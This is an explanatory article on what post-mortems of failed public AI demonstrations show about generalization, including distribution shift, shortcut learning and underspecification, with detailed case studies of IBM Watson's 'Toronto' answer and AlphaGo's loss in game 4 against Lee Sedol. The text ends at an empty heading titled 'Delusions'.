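# What Post-Mortems of Failed Public AI Demonstrations Revealed About Generalization

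## What a public demonstration tests and what generalization means

On 24 October 2020, the Scottish football club Inverness Caledonian Thistle streamed a match through a camera that used AI to follow the ball. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 80*, the camera repeatedly followed a linesman's bald head instead. Gizmodo's *AI Camera Mistakenly Tracks Referee's Bald Head Instead of Soccer Ball* reports that the club had announced the streaming service a couple of weeks earlier.

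A public demonstration is an event, contest or launch at which a developer shows what an AI system can do. Some have gone wrong in front of large audiences. IBM's quiz program Watson answered "Toronto" to a clue about US cities, two driverless cars collided at a contest in 2007, and several chatbots misbehaved within days of their release. After such a failure, someone, usually the developer, may write a post-mortem, an account of what happened and why. In many post-mortems, the explanation involves generalization, which means performing well in conditions that the training data, or the designers' tests and assumptions, did not cover.

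### Training data, distribution shift and rare cases

A distribution shift is a difference between the conditions a system was built on and those it is used in. Suppose developers are building a phone app that names garden birds from photographs. They collect many labelled pictures, the training data, and adjust the program until its answers match the labels. Nearly all the pictures come from gardens in summer. In January, a user photographs a robin on snow, in poor light, with its feathers fluffed out. Most of the user's winter photographs will differ from the training data in the same way.

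A blackbird with white plumage poses another problem, that of the rare case. It can turn up in a July garden exactly like the ones in the training data, but so seldom that the developers' collection may contain one or none, so the program has learned almost nothing about it. Rare cases are easy to miss because they barely change an average. A winter test would show a drop in the app's accuracy, but if one picture in ten thousand shows a white blackbird, getting every one of them wrong lowers the score by only a hundredth of a percentage point.

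Tests made up entirely of unusual cases can reveal failures that an average score hides. *ClinEdge* (2026) tested seven current AI systems on 32 edge cases from real patients, at a level expected of a trainee surgeon. The systems passed 47 of 224 evaluations, or 21%. The best systems passed eight cases and the worst passed five, a gap too small to rank them. Edge cases tend to be hard as well as rare, so rarity alone may not explain the low pass rate.

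### Two senses of generalization

The AI researcher Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, informally defined generalization as "the ability to handle situations (or tasks) that differ from previously encountered situations". He distinguished two senses by who must not have encountered the situation before. In "system-centric" generalization, the situation must be new to the learning system. The bird app generalizes in this sense if it correctly names birds in photographs outside its training data. In "developer-aware" generalization, the situation must be new to both the system and its developer. This sense also covers programs that learn nothing and follow rules an engineer wrote by hand.

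The contest cars of 2007 mostly ran on hand-written rules. *The MIT–Cornell Collision and Why It Happened* (Fletcher, Teller and colleagues, 2008) explains that the software of MIT's car treated an obstacle inside an intersection as something like a signpost, a traffic island or an encroaching tree. That rule is sensible unless another car stops in the intersection. The failure arose because the designers had not accounted for that situation, not because a training set was too small or a learned pattern was misapplied. An engineer can read such a rule and rewrite it, whereas the developers of a learned model usually have to change its data or its training and then test whether the change worked.

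Chollet also graded generalization by how far it reaches. A noughts-and-crosses program that works through every possible position does not generalize at all, because it never meets a position it hasn't covered. "Local" generalization means handling new examples of a familiar kind, such as new photographs for a program that tells cats from dogs. "Broad" generalization means handling situations across a wide field that the creators could not have foreseen, without further human help. Chollet's examples include driving anywhere in the real world. "Extreme" generalization extends to entirely new kinds of task. Much of the embarrassment at demonstrations probably arises because the engineers have measured local generalization while the audience expects broad generalization.

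### Shortcuts and underspecification

Developers usually test a learned model by splitting their data at random, training on one part and scoring the model on the other. The test examples are new to the model but come from the same source as the training examples. Two papers from 2020 explain how a model can do very well on such a test and still fail outside it.

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes models that rely on a cue that only happens to work in training. In a toy experiment, a small neural network learned to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout, but dropped to random guessing when the researchers moved the shapes, because it had learned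 to classify them by position. At least three rules fitted the original pictures equally well (shape, position, and the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller), so testing on pictures with the same layout could not show which rule the network had learned.

The same thing happens in serious applications. Geirhos and colleagues cite a program that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognize the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, which let it guess reasonably well from that hospital's usual rate of pneumonia. They describe such errors as a failure to generalize "in the intended direction". The program did apply a learned rule to new scans, but the rule was about hospitals rather than signs of pneumonia.

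Larger models still rely on shortcuts. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, gave four leading models of late 2025 the questions from six image and video benchmarks without the pictures. The models kept on average 70 to 80% of their normal accuracy and often described the missing image in detail. The researchers then trained a small text-only model on the questions from a chest X-ray benchmark. On held-out questions, it beat the leading models, and it beat human radiologists by more than 10% on average. A high score on these benchmarks is therefore weak evidence that a model uses the picture, though the results don't prove that the large models ignore a picture when they have one. *MedQA-MM* (2026) applies a similar check to medical questions, using one guessing model that sees only the answer options and another that also sees the question.

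Underspecification is a related weakness, and it concerns the training process more than any one model. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, start from the way developers choose a model. Out of a large family of possible models, training looks for a model f with a low average error on data from the training distribution P:

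R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)], with (X, Y) drawn from P

Here X is an input, Y is the correct answer, and ℓ measures how wrong the model's answer is. The process is underspecified when many different models reach about the same low R. Similarly, a system with more unknowns than equations can have many solutions, with nothing in the problem to pick out the right one. The resulting model can then depend on something as arbitrary as the random seed, the number that sets its starting values.

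To detect this, D'Amour and colleagues trained models that differed only in such arbitrary choices and confirmed that their ordinary test scores matched. They then gave the models stress tests, which are sets of inputs designed to probe one particular behaviour, such as accuracy on images from a different instrument. The models' results diverged in image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and prediction from health records. This divergence is a sign of underspecification, which produces some models that fail and some that do not. If the training set itself makes a bad cue useful, as when doctors have already drawn ink marks around the skin lesions they think are cancerous, every well-trained model should learn the cue and fail in the same way. The two problems can also combine, since models that differ only in their seed may learn different shortcuts.

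More recently, *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) argued that in medical imaging, if two copies of the same model can differ noticeably because of their seeds, a small lead of one model over another means less than it seems to. Simulations in the paper indicate that stronger evidence is needed to claim that one model is better. Current work on AI agents also uses "underspecification" in a second sense. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026), the user's instructions are underspecified, so an agent has to guess which system to change or how far to go.

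The audience at a demonstration sees only one trained copy of a model. Because of underspecification, another copy with the same test scores might have completed the demonstration without failing, or might have failed at a different point.

### How a demonstration differs from a benchmark

A benchmark is a fixed set of test problems with known answers. According to Chollet, anyone can repeat the test, every system gets the same problems, and running it many times costs little. Demonstrations mostly lack these advantages. A match or a launch happens once or a few times, and one error in one evening is compatible with a very wide range of true error rates.

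The organizers choose the conditions, which generally makes a demonstration easier than ordinary use. Against that, an opponent, a guest or a crowd of users is free to do something nobody rehearsed. The 2007 contest, which the US defence research agency DARPA ran on a disused air base, had both features. DARPA closed the course to other traffic and gave the teams its road map a day ahead. It also put eleven full-sized driverless cars on those roads together, along with cars driven by people, which no one had done before. (The boundary is not sharp. Chollet counts an earlier DARPA driving contest among competitions built on benchmarks.)

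The main reason to take demonstrations seriously as evidence is that spectators and opponents are free to choose what the system faces. A random test set contains the same accidental patterns as the data it came from, including any that the system can use as a shortcut. Spectators and opponents are not bound by those patterns, so they can expose a shortcut without knowing that it exists. But their choices are not a representative sample of anything, so a demonstration can establish that a weakness exists but is a poor way to measure how common it is.

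Viewers of a live-streamed demonstration also see each error as it happens, whereas a benchmark score combines errors into a percentage. People share video clips of the errors that look funny or alarming, whatever fault caused them, so how well known a failure is says little about how much it matters.

### What a post-mortem can draw on

Investigators can begin with logs, the records a system keeps of its inputs, internal states and outputs. Fletcher and colleagues, who came from both teams involved, had the logs of the two cars and the webcast of the race. Some systems also store internal scores, such as a confidence score, which estimates how likely an answer or move is to be right. Investigators can use this score to tell whether the system rated a wrong answer or move as unlikely to be right or as nearly certain.

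Engineers can also replay a failure by running changed software on the recorded situation. *Discrete and Continuous, Probabilistic Anticipation for Autonomous Robots in Urban Environments* (2013) applied a newer method of predicting other vehicles' movements to the moments before the 2007 collision. The method's prediction for 2.5 seconds ahead was an almost certain crash, and the paper concludes that the method could have prevented the accident. The prediction is good evidence that the information needed to anticipate the crash was available. The evidence for prevention is weaker, because the collision was a motivating example for the work and one replayed crash cannot show how often the method would have braked unnecessarily during the rest of the race.

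Engineers can also retrain a learned model. They can add the missing kind of example and see whether the error disappears, or train several copies with different random seeds and see whether they all make the same error. Retraining comes closest to an experiment, but it requires the data, code and computing power, and outsiders often have only the company's statement.

*AI's Confusion Over a Bald Head* (Forziati, 2020) reports that Pixellot, which makes the camera technology used at Inverness, told The Verge that the linesman's head looked like the ball, that the camera angle made his head appear to be inside the pitch, and that the match ball was yellow. If Pixellot is right, a different ball or camera position might have prevented the mistake. Each of these is a contributing factor, one of several conditions without which the failure would not have happened as it did. Calling one of them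 "the root cause" is often more a decision about what to repair or whom to blame than a finding.

Fletcher and colleagues listed seven factors, spread across both cars, that contributed to their collision. They considered one a plain bug, an error in how MIT's software drew the lanes. They thought the other six reflected hard trade-offs in how a robot perceives a road and plans its movements. A single accident can therefore be only partly a failure to generalize, and investigators who stop at the first cause they find will misjudge how large that part is.

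### Three questions for every case

An explanation of a failed demonstration should name the part of the system that went wrong and give evidence for it, which "the AI got confused" does not do. The source of the explanation also matters, because the system's builders have the best access to the evidence and the strongest interest in a harmless explanation.

A demonstration can fail because the system did not generalize or because of an ordinary fault, such as a software bug, an overload, a hardware failure or a wrong instruction. The useful test is whether the same system would have failed in familiar conditions, as it would with an ordinary fault. A humanoid robot built on a Qualcomm computing platform collapsed on stage at the Computex trade show in 2026, and Qualcomm blamed a sudden loss of communication, according to InternetUA's *Фіаско у прямому ефірі* (2026). If that is correct, the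 robot could also have fallen in its own laboratory, and the fall reveals little about how it copes with new surroundings. Often the published evidence does not show whether a system would have failed in familiar conditions. Pixellot's explanation points towards a failure to generalize, but without the training data nobody can tell whether bald officials were a rare case for the camera or whether the ground at Inverness differed from the places where its makers had trained it.

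A cause recurs in deployment when the cause named in a post-mortem appears again later in a system that people use for real work. Similar-looking mistakes do not show that the cause is the same, since a shortcut and a broken connection can both leave a camera pointing the wrong way. Pixellot said it fixed the error soon after the match, but its statement leaves open whether linesmen at other grounds had also drawn cameras off the ball.

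## The builders' explanation of Watson's "Toronto" answer

Pixellot explained its camera's mistake in a brief statement. IBM's engineers wrote technical papers on almost every part of Watson, and the project's leader explained the "Toronto" answer within a day of the broadcast. Outsiders can therefore compare the builders' explanation with how the system worked.

On the American quiz show *Jeopardy!*, the host reads clues phrased as statements, and contestants reply with questions. Watson played a two-game match against Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter, the show's most successful champions. Ferrucci (2013), the computer scientist who led the project, writes that the deciding round took place on 14 January 2011 at IBM's research laboratory in New York State. The match aired from 14 to 16 February. IBM's *Watson, ‘Jeopardy!’ champion* describes a room-sized machine of 90 servers that worked without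 an internet connection. Watson won with $77,147 to Jennings's $24,000 and Rutter's $21,600.

Watson's best-known mistake came at the end of the first game, in Final Jeopardy, a single clue that every contestant has to answer. The category was "U.S. Cities". The clue first described a city whose main airport bears the name of a hero of the Second World War, and then added "its second largest, for a World War II battle". Jennings and Rutter both correctly answered Chicago, whose airports are O'Hare and Midway. Watson answered "What is Toronto?????", with the question marks indicating low confidence.

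### How Watson ranked possible answers

Watson first parsed the clue to find the word that names the kind of thing wanted. In a clue about "this 1984 scarefest", that word is "scarefest", and the answer is a horror film. *A Comparison of Hard Filters and Soft Evidence for Answer Typing* (Welty, Murdock and colleagues, 2012) reported about 5,000 different type words in 20,000 past clues. Roughly one in eight new clues used a type word not seen before, and 15% of clues had no specific type word. The Chicago clue seems to belong to that 15%, since the only word in it that stands for the answer is "its". A human contestant gets the type from the category title.

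In the second step, Watson searched a store of encyclopedias, books and other texts and collected hundreds of candidate answers, whatever their type. In tests on 3,500 past clues, the top 500 candidates included the correct answer 87% of the time.

More than 100 scoring algorithms then rated each candidate. Some compared it with passages of text, some checked dates or places, and some checked whether it was the right type of answer. One of the type checks used complete lists of countries, US presidents and the like. A candidate missing from the relevant list lost points but was not eliminated.

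The engineers had started with a stricter design that considered only candidates of a recognized type. They estimated that the recognizer caught about 70% of what it should, and that the step for inferring the type from the clue did about as well. Both had to succeed, so the design could keep at most about half of the correct answers (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49). The recognized types also covered fewer than half of the clues.

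The last step was to merge the scores. Gondek, Lally and colleagues, in *A framework for merging and ranking of answers in DeepQA* (DeepQA was the software behind Watson), give the formula for a candidate's confidence score:

f(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + βₘxₘ)))

Each x is one piece of evidence about the candidate, and each β is the weight for that kind of evidence. The function turns the weighted sum into a number between 0 and 1, and the candidate with the highest number ranks first. A training program, rather than a person, set the weights to best separate right from wrong answers in about 25,000 past clues. Those clues yielded 5.7 million pairs of a clue and a candidate, each with 550 features.

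Watson repeated this calculation in several phases. An early phase kept the best 100 candidates, a middle one adjusted the weights for unusual classes of clue, and a later one kept the best five candidates. Final Jeopardy clues were one such class, because they differ from ordinary clues in topic and complexity, and the engineers had too few of them to train a good model from scratch.

Watson's engineers knew that a candidate answer of the wrong type could rank first. Gondek and colleagues discuss a clue that asks for the country a traveller can reach through Sunan International Airport. Most texts link the airport to the city of Pyongyang, and that evidence could outweigh the fact that Pyongyang is not a country. The engineers had Watson count Pyongyang's evidence toward North Korea as well, because Pyongyang is in North Korea. The same method could not have helped Chicago outrank Toronto,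 because neither city is inside the other.

### A calculation with invented numbers

This example uses invented numbers and only two features. Suppose Watson's texts support Toronto slightly better than Chicago, and the training program has assigned a low weight to how well an answer fits the category.

| | Toronto | Chicago |
|---|---|---|
| Text evidence (weight 5) | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Fit with "U.S. Cities" (weight 0.5) | 0 | 1 |
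| Weighted sum, starting from β₀ = −5 | −1.0 | −1.5 |
| Confidence | 27% | 18% |

Toronto leads by 1.0 (5 × 0.2) on the texts, and Chicago's fit with the category makes up only 0.5 of that. If the category weight were 2, Chicago's confidence would rise to 50% and Toronto's would stay at 27%. Any category weight above 1 puts Chicago, the right answer, first. If Toronto also gets a partial fit of 0.4, because some American towns share its name, the category favors Chicago by less, so the weight has to exceed about 1.7.

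Training selects the weights that work best over a whole set of clues, so it is unlikely to produce such a weight if category titles are often misleading. A literal title gets the same weight as a pun. Watson could use different weights for different classes of clue, but the engineers picked those classes by hand. Gondek and colleagues list classes that include puzzles, multiple choice, dates and numbers, but none for titles that state the answer type outright.

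### The competing explanations

Ferrucci explained on IBM's blog that Watson tended to downgrade category titles because they "only weakly suggest" the expected answer, according to *IBM's Watson Wins in 'Jeopardy,' Needs Lessons in U.S. Geography* (Rashid, 2011). He said Watson would have given American cities more weight if the clue itself had contained the words "U.S. city". He added that Toronto, Canada, has an American League baseball team, and that several American towns are also named Toronto. TIME's *Why Did Watson Think Toronto Is A U.S. City on 'Jeopardy!'?* mentions one in Illinois, which is too small to have an airport.

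The category weight is the best supported of these reasons, since it fits the design described in the technical papers. Ferrucci also told Markoff (2011), in *Computer Wins on ‘Jeopardy!’*, that Watson's data had many cases in which the title was "U.S. cities" and the answers were "countries, European cities, people, mayors". Toronto's American League baseball team explains much less, since Chicago has one too. It could have narrowed the gap between the cities but could hardly have put Toronto ahead.

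The missing word "city" may have mattered, but Watson also gave the wrong type of answer when the clue did state the type. IEEE Spectrum's *Watson AI Crushes Humans in Second Round of Jeopardy* describes a clue from the same evening that asked for a period of art. Watson named an artist, although the correct period was on its list with a low score. MIT Technology Review's *Watson on Jeopardy, Part 2* recounts another clue, which asked for the "anatomical oddity" of the gymnast George Eyser, who was missing a leg. Watson answered "leg", naming a body part rather than an oddity.

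"We failed to deeply understand what was going on there," Ferrucci told Markoff. He seems to be admitting that the team could not fully explain the error, though he may have meant that Watson had a poor grasp of the clue. Under either reading, Ferrucci's reasons are informed guesses about contributing factors. Good Morning America reported that, according to IBM's blog, the mistake puzzled even the developers. None of these accounts gives the individual scores for Toronto and Chicago or describes a rerun with a different category weight. Outsiders could not easily do that rerun. Four years after the match, *Explaining Watson Polymath Style* reported no known replication of Watson's results.

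Mike Moran, who had worked with the IBM researchers, gave a second explanation in The Conference Board's *Eight Years Later, What Did We Learn from Watson Winning Jeopardy?* (2019). He wrote that the researchers had at first used the category to limit Watson's answers, but switched this limit off because so many category titles are jokes or puns that Watson got more answers right without it. According to Moran, they overlooked the fact that Final Jeopardy titles are never jokes. His account is second-hand, was written eight years after the event, and swaps the hero and the battle in the clue.

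An experiment by Welty and colleagues makes the first half of Moran's story believable. They changed only how the version of Watson that played the match handled answer types. With one type recognizer acting as a strict filter, 55.3% of its answers to the 3,500 test clues were correct. Removing all type scoring raised this to 65.5%. When the same recognizer added a score instead of removing candidates, accuracy was 67.9%, and with the full set of type scorers it was 70.4%. The strict filter produced about 530 fewer correct answers than the full set. But the filter worked on type words in the clue, not on category titles, so the experiment can't confirm that IBM ever had a category filter or show why the team dropped it.

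The second half, about Final Jeopardy, is harder to reconcile with the papers. The engineers trained a separate adjustment for these clues, which might have given category titles more weight. Gondek and colleagues do not report how it weighted titles, and it had few examples to learn from. Kalyanpur, Patwardhan and colleagues also point out, in *Fact-based question decomposition in DeepQA*, that it was difficult to prove a change had worked on Final Jeopardy clues.

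IBM's development method made this kind of oversight easy. *Tools and Methods for Building Watson* (Brown, Epstein and colleagues, 2013) describes a "metrics-driven" method that relied on extensive experiments with new and improved components. Gondek and colleagues report more than 7,000 experiments with their framework. A full game has 60 ordinary clues and one Final Jeopardy clue. If a new rule raised accuracy on Final Jeopardy by ten percentage points and changed nothing else, accuracy over the whole game would rise by about 0.16 percentage points, and an engineer who looked only at the overall figure would probably not notice.

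Team members reportedly gave a third explanation at a panel discussion after the broadcast. In this account, Watson detected that the clue had two parts but could extract almost nothing from the second, which leaves out the words "airport" and "named". If so, Watson could not use the more distinctive fact, the airport named for a battle (Midway), and had to search for a city whose largest airport is named for a war hero. Clues with several facts were a known difficulty, and Kalyanpur and colleagues developed a method for splitting them up.

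This explanation is compatible with the other two. A poorly parsed clue would weaken the text evidence for Chicago, and a low category weight would keep the category's title from making up the difference. Nobody has shown how much each contributed, or whether correcting just one would have been enough.

Distribution shift probably did not cause the error. Watson had trained on past clues from the same show, and the engineers had tested it on thousands of others. *Analysis of Watson's Strategies for Playing Jeopardy!* (Tesauro, Gondek and colleagues, 2014) lists US Cities, along with US Presidents and Shakespeare, as a category in which Watson had unusually low confidence. The match version got nearly 30% of ordinary test clues wrong, so one wrong answer in Final Jeopardy was unremarkable. It attracted attention because viewers could immediately see that it was wrong.

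The error does not look like an ordinary fault either, since Watson could have made it with every part working as designed. Most plausibly, giving category titles little weight worked on average but not for titles that literally describe the answer, which people recognize immediately. If Moran is right, the designers' assumption about titles held for the clues on the board but not for Final Jeopardy, and in that limited sense the error was a failure to generalize.

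### The wager and the confidence score

Contestants bet on Final Jeopardy after seeing the category but before seeing the clue. Markoff and Rashid both report that Watson bet $947. Newser's *Jeopardy Supercomputer Slips Up but Still Wins Big on Day 2*, which relies on another outlet's report, gives $975. IBM's history of the match doesn't include the amount. The $947 figure is better supported because Markoff and Rashid draw most directly on IBM's researchers.

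Watson bet $947 before it received the Final Jeopardy clue, so the bet did not reflect its confidence in "Toronto." According to Rashid, Ferrucci praised the small bet as a sign that Watson knew it didn't know the answer, but this confuses Watson's confidence in its answer with its forecast for the category. Tesauro and colleagues explain that Watson based its Final Jeopardy bets on the size of its lead and on how accurate it expected to be. A model trained on thousands of past categories predicted that accuracy from the category title alone. The small bet suggests that IBM's software had identified a weak category in advance.

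Watson calculated its confidence in the answer only after reading the clue. Rashid gives this as about 30%, while other accounts put it at 13 or 14%. The 30% figure may come from a mix-up with a correct guess earlier in the same game, for which Discover's *Jeopardy, Day 2* reports a confidence of 32%. The available IBM papers do not settle which figure is correct. Both are well below the roughly 50% that Watson normally needed to press the buzzer, so it would have stayed silent on an ordinary clue.

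The threshold was useful because Watson's low-confidence answers were usually wrong. In the tests by Welty and colleagues, the match version got 70.4% of all clues right and 87.4% of the 70% on which it was most confident, which implies that it got only about 31% of the remaining clues right. A confidence score of either 14% or 30% was therefore a real warning about "Toronto," but the rules of Final Jeopardy forced Watson to answer anyway.

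Moran argues that a person who saw Watson's list of candidates would have rejected Toronto and chosen Chicago, which was second. IBM had a similar arrangement in mind for medicine, with doctors putting questions to a version of Watson. The argument works for an error this obvious, but if Watson's first choice had been Denver, the list would have looked sensible, and only the low score would have given a reader reason to doubt it.

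### The repeated "1920s" answer

Watson had made a simpler mistake on the first evening, in a category that asked contestants to name a decade. Jennings answered with the 1920s, which the host ruled wrong. Watson then buzzed in and gave the same answer. The correct decade was the 1910s. Watson received its clues as text and could not hear the other players.

The engineers knew that they could learn a lot from a rival's mistake. Tesauro and colleagues give the example of a clue about a university in New Jersey. Once somebody has wrongly said Princeton, the answer is almost certainly Rutgers. They also calculate that a human contestant who starts out 80% sure should be only 50% sure after two opponents have answered wrongly. In their formulas for Watson, its confidence stays the same in both situations. They also assume that Watson's errors are unrelated to those of its human opponents, so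 a clue that has misled Jennings is treated as no more likely to mislead Watson.

Those formulas controlled buzzing near the end of a game and did not cause the repeated answer. But their assumption fails on the "1920s" clue, because a human champion and Watson both chose the same wrong decade. To avoid the repeat, Watson needed to receive its opponents' answers as text and have a rule against repeating one the host had already rejected. More training clues would not have solved the problem. The same thing could have happened in any practice game where a human first gave the wrong answer that Watson ranked highest, so it was more a gap in the design than a failure in unfamiliar conditions.

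## The builders' explanation of AlphaGo's lost game

Watson's low confidence in "Toronto" was a fair warning. By contrast, AlphaGo, a Go program from the London company DeepMind, lost a game in March 2016 after making a mistake while its own estimate had it comfortably ahead. The game was the fourth of five in Seoul against Lee Sedol, a South Korean professional with 18 world titles. AlphaGo won the other four.

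In Go, Black and White take turns placing stones on the intersections of a 19-by-19 grid, each trying to surround more of the board than the other. A player who completely surrounds an opposing group captures it and removes it from the board. White received 7.5 points for moving second, which ruled out a tie. A win by half a point counts as much as a win by fifty, and a player who sees no hope of winning can resign.

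David Silver, AlphaGo's lead researcher, explained in a 2020 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast why computers found it so hard to judge who is ahead in Go. Strong players rarely capture each other's stones, so both sides usually have about the same number on the board. Who is ahead depends on which loosely outlined areas will become territory, perhaps hundreds of moves later.

### How AlphaGo chose a move

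*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes the version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion, Fan Hui, in October 2015. The version that played in Seoul was stronger but had the same main parts.

The policy network gives every legal move in a position a probability. It learned from about 28 million positions in games between strong amateurs on an internet server, so its probabilities estimate how likely such a player is to make a move more than how good the move is. On positions held back from training, it predicted the human's move 57% of the time. DeepMind then improved a copy by having it play against itself, and the copy beat the original in more than 80% of their games. But AlphaGo used the original to guide its search, because the full program played better that way. Silver and colleagues suggest that the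 original worked better because people consider a more diverse set of promising moves.

AlphaGo's value network estimates who will win from a given position. DeepMind's first version failed to generalize. The researchers trained it on complete human games, in which successive positions differ by one stone but share the same result, and the network memorized the results. Its average squared error was 0.19 on the training positions and 0.37 on new ones. The researchers then trained it on 30 million positions, each from a separate self-play game, and the two errors were almost equal, at 0.226 and 0.234.

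Tree search combines the networks by trying out sequences of moves. Each trial, or simulation, starts at the current position and works down a branching tree of possible continuations. At every position s in the tree, the program follows the move a with the highest total of

Q(s,a) + u(s,a), where u(s,a) = c × P(s,a) × √(Σ N(s,b)) / (1 + N(s,a))

Q is the average result of earlier simulations through that move, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. A 70% chance of winning corresponds to a Q of 0.4. The second term, u, is a bonus for exploring. P is the policy network's probability for the move, also called its prior. N(s,a) is the number of times the search has tried the move, and the sum under the root is the total for all moves from that position. The constant c sets how much the program explores, and the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) gives AlphaGo's value as 5. The bonus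 is large for likely moves with few trials and shrinks each time the search tries the move again.

When a simulation reaches the edge of the tree, the program averages two scores for the position there, one from the value network and one from playing the game out to the end with a much faster and cruder move predictor. It then uses the average to update Q for every move along the path. When time is up, the program plays the move with the most trials and keeps the part of the tree below it for the next turn.

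### A move with a prior of 1 in 10,000

Suppose a million simulations have passed through a position, so the square root in the formula is 1,000. The leading move has received nearly all of them, so its own bonus is negligible. Two other moves each average 0.2 lower, which means their chance of winning is ten percentage points lower. The policy network gives one of them a prior of 20% and the other 0.01%. The search returns to either move only while its bonus exceeds 0.2.

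The bonus for the 20% move is 5 × 0.2 × 1,000 / (1 + N), or 1,000 / (1 + N), which falls to 0.2 after about 5,000 trials. The bonus for the 1-in-10,000 move is 5 × 0.0001 × 1,000 / (1 + N), or 0.5 / (1 + N), which falls below 0.2 after two trials.

Running a hundred times as many simulations would raise those two trials only to about 24. In the 2015 version, a move needed roughly 40 trials before the program added the resulting position to its tree and began comparing the possible replies. Some later programs are stricter. *Monte-Carlo Graph Search for AlphaZero* (2020) describes one that counts every untried move as a loss.

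If a move's first few trials raise its average value, Q, above the leading move's, Q alone is enough for the search to keep simulating it, however low a prior probability the policy network gave it.

### Game 4

Lee played White on 13 March. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, writes in *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (2016), the company's log of the match, that AlphaGo held a strong position for the first half of the game. With move 78, Lee wedged a white stone between two black ones in the centre of the board. Hassabis soon identified AlphaGo's reply, move 79, as the mistake. His message, reproduced in Business Insider's *Humanity's best Go player finally beat Google's DeepMind computer* (2016), adds that the program registered the problem only around move 87. Its estimated chance of winning was still about 70% at move 79.

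Such a delay is normal for programs like AlphaGo. In *Was the ear-reddening move a divine move?*, the forum user lightvector explains that a network's evaluation may not reflect the danger to a group of stones until the killing move is on the board. Once the search reaches positions after that move, the network scores them correctly and the average drops. In game 4, it took eight more moves before enough of the search reached such positions.

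AlphaGo then played a string of bad moves, roughly from move 87 to move 101, and resigned after move 180. Spectators could easily see that these moves were bad, but AlphaGo was already losing by then, and its estimate of its chances was no longer too high. The moves follow from the program's objective. In training, a win scored +1 and a loss −1, whatever the margin. A human who is behind usually keeps the score close and waits for an error. For AlphaGo, once every continuation seemed to lose, a move that threw away points was no worse than one that saved them, and a crude threat that worked only if Lee ignored it could be rated highest. The program was also indifferent to the margin when it was ahead. Okun, reporting from a Go summit in China in May 2017, describes how a later AlphaGo let the Chinese champion Ke Jie finish within half a point.

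The mistake at move 79 was much harder to see. In *Sedol's wedge in game 4 against AlphaGo*, a forum discussion from the time, Solomon argued that a reply on a neighbouring point would have left Lee worse off. Another participant noted that An Younggil, a professional who commented on the game, said he had missed that reply while watching. The position was difficult as well as unusual, so unfamiliarity may not fully explain the mistake.

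### Where the 1-in-10,000 figure comes from

Many accounts give odds of 1 in 10,000 for Lee's move 78, and many give the same odds for move 37 of game 2, a move by AlphaGo that commentators first took for an error. Both figures come from DeepMind. In its statement after the match, which Google published, DeepMind wrote that move 37 had a 1 in 10,000 chance "of being played by a human" and gave the same chance for move 78. Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo*, the company's current page on the project, repeats both figures.

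The figures are almost certainly outputs of the policy network, since it was trained to predict human moves. Some retellings change their meaning. Hurley, in *Where does AlphaGo go now?* (2025), writes that AlphaGo expected only 1 in 10,000 human players to choose move 37, which turns a probability for one position into a proportion of players. The figure is also very round, and the network's published accuracy measures how often its first choice was correct, which is little evidence of how reliable its smallest probabilities are.

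AlphaGo gave moves 37 and 78 the same low prior, yet its search still found move 37. This weakens a popular explanation of the loss, that move 78 was so improbable that AlphaGo had never looked at it. Early trials of move 37 presumably scored well, while those of move 78 did not, or the search would have prepared for it. The low prior can explain why AlphaGo had little analysis ready when Lee played move 78, but not why the move's score stayed poor.

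In the discussion that Solomon took part in, one participant suggested that AlphaGo misread the position because it had so little earlier analysis to reuse. Another replied that the program spent its usual minute or so on move 79, and that more time would probably not have helped, since the estimate stayed high until move 87. Silver's figures support the reply. According to Okun, Silver said the Seoul version examined 100,000 moves a second, or about six million in a minute, and at move 79 all of that search went into the position after the wedge.

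### What the team found

Hurley reports that Silver cancelled the team's sightseeing for the next day so they could look for a fault. They found no bugs. Team member Ioannis Antonoglou told Hurley that "the bug was that Lee Sedol came up with" an ingenious move. A one-day search can miss things, but nothing DeepMind has said since points to an ordinary fault.

Aja Huang, who placed AlphaGo's stones on the board in Seoul, discussed the game in a talk at Leiden University on 29 June 2016. Notes from the talk appear in *AlphaGo "Bug" Is Fixed*, a forum thread that wineandgolover started. On a slide, Huang listed possible causes with question marks after them: a horizon effect, a weak value network, and too few similar positions in the training set.

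A horizon effect occurs when the decisive moves lie too deep in the tree for the search to reach. Depth alone is an unlikely explanation here, because the Seoul version could look 50 moves ahead and its estimate fell only eight moves after the mistake. But the search goes that deep only along the lines it tries most often. If Lee's best continuation included another move with a very low prior probability, the search could have hardly tried that continuation even if it was well within 50 moves.

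A weak value network fits the record better, since AlphaGo's estimate of its chance of winning stayed near 70% while the position was going wrong. The shortage of similar positions is consistent with this explanation because it gives a reason for the weakness. The network learned from games in which the policy networks chose nearly all the moves, and those networks would seldom play a wedge like Lee's. To add variety, DeepMind's 2015 version included one random move in each training game, just before the position that went into the data. But random moves are usually blunders, so brilliant surprises would have remained rare. If the shortage was the cause, the value network failed in game 4 to generalize to a rare case.

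Huang said that the latest version handled the position correctly. The note-taker understood the remedy to be mostly more training, which would change both networks at once. The improvement therefore doesn't show which part had failed, and one corrected position is weak evidence about others. Someone in the audience asked Huang how many similar weaknesses remained, but the notes don't include an answer.

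Silver had raised that difficulty on the day of the loss. In a statement that the news site beSUCCESS published, he said it was hard to predict where "holes in its knowledge" would occur and hard to find them "from internal evaluations alone". In DeepMind's own tests, the 2015 version won 494 of 495 games against other Go programs, but those programs were all far weaker, so they could seldom have exposed a subtle misjudgement.

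DeepMind has publicly explained the loss in short messages, a slide and interviews, which are much less detailed than IBM's papers on Watson. It has not expanded this account since. In *From games to biology and beyond*, an essay for the match's tenth anniversary, Hassabis (2026) celebrates move 37 but does not mention game 4.

### "Delusions"

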